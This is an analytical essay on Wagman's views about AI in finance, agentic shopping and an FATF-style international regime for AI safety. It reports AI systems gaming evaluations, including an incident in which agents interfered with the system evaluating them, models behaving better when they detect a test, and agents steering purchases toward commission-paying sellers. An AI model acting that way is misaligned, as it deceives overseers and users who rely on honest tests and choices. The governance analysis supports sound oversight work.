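Wagman's evidence about AI inside financial companies came from Rapyd, which had automated much of its work on new clients. Staff put all of a client's documents in one place, and the AI extracts the details and checks them against company policy. In one case it found that a passport number did not match the client's other papers. The example is a good illustration but weak evidence of AI's advantage, since much simpler software can compare two numbers. Wagman gave no error rates for the AI or for the employees it replaced.

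She expects this kind of automation to create an "inverted labor pyramid" in financial firms. These firms have traditionally had many junior employees who pass difficult cases up to a few managers. In the inverted pyramid, AI does most of the junior work, and a larger group of experts checks the results and sets the policies. The experts matter because a faulty AI system can repeat the same mistake across every service that uses it.

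The Innovator's interviewer raised experiments by Lior Zalmanson and Yotam Liel of Tel Aviv University, who found that a growing number of people accept nonsensical AI answers without question. Wagman replied that this was why firms need experts. But experts can also become too trusting, especially if the AI is usually right. A longer-term problem is that today's experts often learned by doing the junior work she expects to disappear.

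She was more worried about fraud. Generative AI can imitate a customer's voice or produce a fake passport that passes a bank's identity checks. It also makes it easy to tailor a scam to one person. A friend of hers fell for a fake invitation to speak about her specialty at a well-known conference, and Wagman said AI agents can now write such messages in seconds from what people post on LinkedIn. She argued that AI detects deepfakes better than people do, but she offered no figures, and criminals can improve their fakes as the detectors improve.

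The 2026 lecture covered a wider set of dangers, including loss of privacy, market manipulation and the concentration of economic power in platforms that hold a lot of data. Wagman is also writing a book called *Synthetic Agents, Real Money*. In June 2026, Cybertech's biography still listed it as forthcoming, and there is no sign of a publisher's listing since. She also teaches courses on innovation in finance and for future chief AI officers.

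The difficulties are easiest to see in a single purchase, such as concert tickets, one of Wagman's examples. Suppose a woman lets her agent use her bank card and tells it to buy two seats as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $200 in total.

The agent reaches the ticket site within a second of the sale opening, as a tout's bot would, so the seller needs to know whether a real customer sent it. The bank has already checked the woman's identity, but now it must also establish that the agent is hers and not one a thief set up in her name. Some of the bank's usual clues are less helpful because the agent may run on a technology company's servers and shop at any hour.

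The agent then buys two seats behind a pillar for $198, and she cannot return them. The price is within her limit, but it is hard to say whether she agreed to the purchase. On an ordinary website she would have looked at the seating plan before buying. Here she approved a rule in advance, and the agent decided everything the rule left out. The agent may also favour one ticket site over a better one if its developer earns a commission there, an example of the commercial bias that Wagman warned about in her lecture.

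Suppose the tickets are fake and the seller has vanished. The woman can say that she never chose this seller, while the developer can answer that she authorised the agent to choose. Nobody stole her card, and the bank can point out that the payment was within her instructions. *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, says it is unclear how governments will regulate such purchases. In the summer of 2026, the *July 14* issue of the trade newsletter The Agentic Commerce Frontier still listed identity, authorisation and liability among the unresolved questions.

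Companies are working on technical standards for these transactions, which representatives of Visa and Stripe discussed at Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce* (2025). An agent could, for example, carry a digitally signed record of who sent it and how much it may spend, which the seller and the bank could check. The record would help settle a later dispute over the price, but not over whether a seat behind a pillar was a reasonable choice.

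Wagman sees agents as a good use for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, because these could make cross-border payments fast and cheap. But a bank can often reverse a card payment after a fraud, while a stablecoin transfer is usually final. If the agent had paid for the fake tickets in stablecoins, the woman would probably have had to find the seller to get her money back.

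## What does she propose for governing AI, and does the FATF comparison hold?

Wagman wants states to govern AI roughly as the FATF governs money. They would agree on common standards, send experts to check whether countries and companies meet them, and penalize those that don't. She makes this case in three short texts for general readers. In the seventeen months between the first and the last, she changed her mind about which danger matters most and which countries have to take part.

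### From a Western alliance to a global coalition

The earliest text is Wagman's *Weaponized AI*, an Ash Center commentary dated 8 April 2025 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025). It is mostly about people who use AI to do harm. She describes how a fake video of a head of state could bring countries close to war before anyone checked it, and how a fraudster posing as a finance chief on a video call got an employee to transfer $25 million. She also worries that AI makes it easier to build biological weapons or attack power grids.

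She argued that "Western countries should join forces" to get governments and companies everywhere to follow the same rules, with the FATF as a model. Each country would write baseline standards for safe AI development into its own policies, and independent experts would audit the results. Companies would have the same duties everywhere, so none could gain by moving to a laxer country. She was a little tentative about legislation. She asked policymakers to consider whether they needed a regulatory framework at all, but in the next sentence she recommended enforceable global standards.

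By 30 May 2026, when Fortune published Wagman's *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, she was more worried about the companies that build AI. That week, Pope Leo XIV had called for governments to regulate AI. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, stood beside him at the Vatican and acknowledged that AI companies' incentives can conflict with doing the right thing.

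Wagman starts with the safety policies that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI have written for themselves. She calls these serious efforts, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides how much to reveal, and its policy does not bind anyone else. In her view, a lab that delays a risky model while a rival goes ahead only loses ground. Governments have the same problem, because the US government cannot credibly hold back American labs if Chinese labs are free to continue. Economists call this a collective action problem, since everyone might prefer a slower race, but whoever slows down first bears the disadvantage alone.

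Wagman overstates one step, because a cautious lab can still prevent accidents with its own models and show regulators that a safeguard is practical. But her main point holds, since one lab's caution doesn't restrain a reckless competitor.

It also explains why she stopped relying on the West. If the problem is a race, an agreement that leaves out one of the two main racers cannot solve it, so in the May article she calls an understanding between the United States and China essential. She adds that this would not be enough without a broader coalition, such as the G20, to keep up the pressure.

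### A lab that fails its review

Under her proposal, countries would first agree on broad norms about risks they all recognise. They would then turn these norms into criteria that measure real-world outcomes, because detailed technical rules would be "obsolete within months". Panels of independent experts from government and industry would assess companies and states. Those that comply would gain trust, cooperation and access to markets, while those that don't would face rising costs.

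Suppose a mid-sized country hosts a lab whose chatbot has customers around the world, and the coalition has agreed that no model should help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under a process criterion, the panel would check whether the lab had written a risk assessment. If the criterion were about outcomes, the panel's biologists would try to get dangerous instructions out of the chatbot themselves. If they succeeded in two days, the lab would have failed, and arguably so would the country, because its regulator let the model through.

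Wagman only outlines the steps after this. The country would presumably get a deadline, then a public warning, and eventually other members would stop their companies from buying the lab's services. Her May article does not explain who would appoint the panel or whether a lab would have to show the panel unreleased models. The industry experts might well work for the lab's competitors. It is also unclear who would hear an appeal, and whether the penalty would fall on the lab alone or on every AI company in the country. If the lab has already published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, they cannot be recalled by penalizing the lab or the country.

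The FATF grades how well a country regulates and supervises its banks, rather than the banks themselves, but Wagman's panels would judge companies directly. That would bring them closer to the source of the danger and make the new body more intrusive than the FATF.

### A pact between countries that don't trust each other

The case is much harder when the lab is American or Chinese. Wagman (2026) discussed it in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, published in Fortune on 15 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for "pacing the frontier", and she asked how either country could slow down without knowing that the other was too.

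She doesn't expect the two governments to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. But she thinks they can agree about catastrophe. Neither gains if people lose control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the development of their own successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm. By the time a model can do these things it may be too late to intervene, so the governments would agree in advance on warning signs. She suggests five:

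- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems carry out on their own
- more and more skilful attempts by AI systems to game their evaluations
- big jumps toward dangerous abilities in biology or hacking
- unusual surges in the use of computing power, a sign of aggressive scaling
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing

The brake would apply when these signs showed that developers were approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up. Developers would then slow or pause specified steps before reaching that capability. Wagman considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit.

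Her list of signs has no thresholds, and some of the signs were already visible when she wrote it. She mentions Amodei's concern about accelerating AI-assisted research and an incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Negotiators would have to set a threshold for each sign, or the brake might apply on the first day.

The signs also differ in how easily a rival could check them. A surge in computing requires chips and electricity, which outsiders have some chance of noticing. The share of research that AI does is in a company's internal records. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is rational for each side.

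Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a slower approach, starting with regular exchanges between technical experts and setting red lines only after the two sides have restored a minimum of trust. If Wagman is right that this trust will never come, the two countries would never reach the stage of setting red lines under this approach.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, share her starting point. They make verification a key part of their proposed agreement because the parties don't trust each other. But they would restrict the scale of AI training from the outset, while Wagman would let development continue until the warning signs appeared. A fixed limit on training is probably easier to check than a judgement about whether safeguards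 are keeping up. It would also require both governments to give up more when they sign, so they may accept Wagman's version more readily.

### Is AI more like banking or nuclear weapons?

Wagman calls nuclear arms control the wrong comparison. States developed nuclear weapons at sites that others could identify and with tests they could verify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Like AI companies, banks compete across borders, and no single bank can contain the risk of terrorism financing. The FATF got both governments and firms to act without needing a treaty, which might have taken decades to ratify.

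Others looked to the FATF before her. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, used it as one precedent for a body that would set standards for AI and monitor compliance. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed certifying jurisdictions instead of individual companies, and tying trade to the certificate. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also suggests making market access depend on compliance with global standards. Wagman adds experience from working inside the FATF, though she has not yet used it to fill in the details of her proposal.

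She also overstates the contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies train the most capable models in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find than a chain of shell companies. Her own warning sign about computing power depends on being able to find these data centres. A pact in which two rivals check each other for cheating also looks a lot like arms control.

A deeper difference between banks and AI labs is where the danger can come from. Customers launder money through a bank, and the FATF asks the bank to watch for it. Much of the misuse in *Weaponized AI* fits this pattern, since a lab can watch for scammers in the same way. Loss of control does not fit, because the danger comes from the lab's own product. A bank that turns away a criminal loses a client, but a lab that pauses development stops its main work. The FATF became a less exact model as Wagman's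 attention moved from misuse to loss of control.

### How well do countries follow the FATF's rules?

Cryptocurrency is probably the best test of the comparison, because there too the FATF was trying to regulate a new technology. In the May article, Wagman wrote that more than 120 countries had adopted the framework, which she says she helped shape. But in 2023 she testified to the Senate that only "a limited number of countries" had implemented it. As of June 2023, four years after the FATF adopted the standards, 75 percent of the countries it had reviewed were not applying them in full. A third had not assessed their risks, and more than half had taken no steps toward implementing the Travel Rule.

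Both statements can be true. A country can pass a law on cryptocurrency exchanges and still miss much of what the FATF requires, and some countries have probably improved in the three years since. But she wants AI reviewers to look at outcomes, and a count of countries that have adopted a framework doesn't measure those.

Slow compliance might matter less for training AI models. A cryptocurrency exchange can operate almost anywhere, but very few countries have the data centres to train a frontier model, so a pact with only a few members could cover most of the training. It would do less to prevent misuse, because a scammer can run a copied or openly published model from any country that tolerates it.

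It is also hard to tell how much the FATF achieves where countries do comply. The headline of Wagman's May article credits the system with bringing down ISIS financing, but in the text she says only that it changed behaviour on a large scale and is "far from perfect". ISIS earned much of its money from oil and taxes in territory it controlled, so its military defeat there probably mattered more than banking rules. The costs are also unclear, at least in Israel, where the State Comptroller found that regulators had never examined them.

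Israel's experience also points to a weakness in the reviews. The country's top rating for financial intelligence was based partly on cases its own officials had supplied. An AI panel could make the same mistake if it saw only the tests a lab chose to show it.

AI reviewers might have an advantage here because they can run thousands of their own tests on a model, whereas FATF assessors cannot rerun a police investigation. The test results would be less reliable if the model behaved better whenever it detected a test, which is one reason manipulated evaluations belong on Wagman's list.

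### Who would punish a failing country?

The FATF's lists work largely because foreign banks fear penalties. A hospital using software from a lab that failed its review has no such fear, so governments would have to create it. They could make companies liable for harm from models that had not passed review, or require cloud providers and chip makers to refuse the lab's business.

Large markets already have some of this power. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that the EU's AI Act places obligations on the most capable general-purpose models, so a foreign lab that wants European customers has a reason to meet them. "Market access" in Wagman's proposal could mean any of these measures, which differ greatly in cost and in who would bear it.

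None of them would work well against the countries that matter most. Few economies depend on the countries on the FATF's blacklist, but the leading AI labs are in the United States and China. A country that barred American models would hurt its own businesses, and the US government could retaliate.

Neither the United States nor China has shown much willingness to let others judge it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. China endorsed multilateral oversight at the same meeting, but according to a column in Jewish World Review, Chinese officials still need to be persuaded that AI safety is not simply a way to hold their country back.

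Wagman's best reply, in the September article, is that no coalition has to force the two countries into a pact if each fears an uncontrolled race more than a pause. That may be true, but then fear of the technology and of each other holds them to the agreement, rather than market access. The FATF-style penalties would mostly apply to everyone else.

The FATF's pace is also a problem, because its reviews of a country are years apart, while AI companies release new models every few months. Wagman prefers standards that focus on outcomes over technical detail, which would keep them from going out of date but would not make the reviews more frequent.

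A two-speed system might work. Evaluators based inside the labs could test models continuously, as Amodei has proposed, while a slower international review checked whether each country's regulator was doing its job. Wagman comes close to this when she writes that such evaluators could supply part of a pact's technical infrastructure. The FATF's experience would be most useful in the slower review.

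### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Eleven days after Wagman's September article, the United States and China announced that they would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, scheduled for November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

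A channel like this would let one side warn the other, which Wagman's pact would also need. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They had not announced shared warning signs or a brake either.

The Paris Call of 9 November is closer to the rest of her design. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed it, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and said they would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that others could compare them. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control,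 even during training.

These commitments cover parts of Wagman's first three steps (norms, criteria and expert reviews) but not the fourth. Developers must support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no penalty for signatories that break their commitments. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the call has no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

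The US government has preferred to work directly with AI companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that President Trump's accord with AI developers lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Wagman thinks this kind of self-regulation cannot restrain a race.

The United Nations has wider membership but has made less progress. It opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance, and he called for a global framework again on 23 November. China hopes to build an alternative set of institutions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Countries could therefore end up choosing between two sets of standards.

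Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, Wagman's preferred forum, in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so neither could leave the negotiations to others as they did in Paris, though either could block an agreement.
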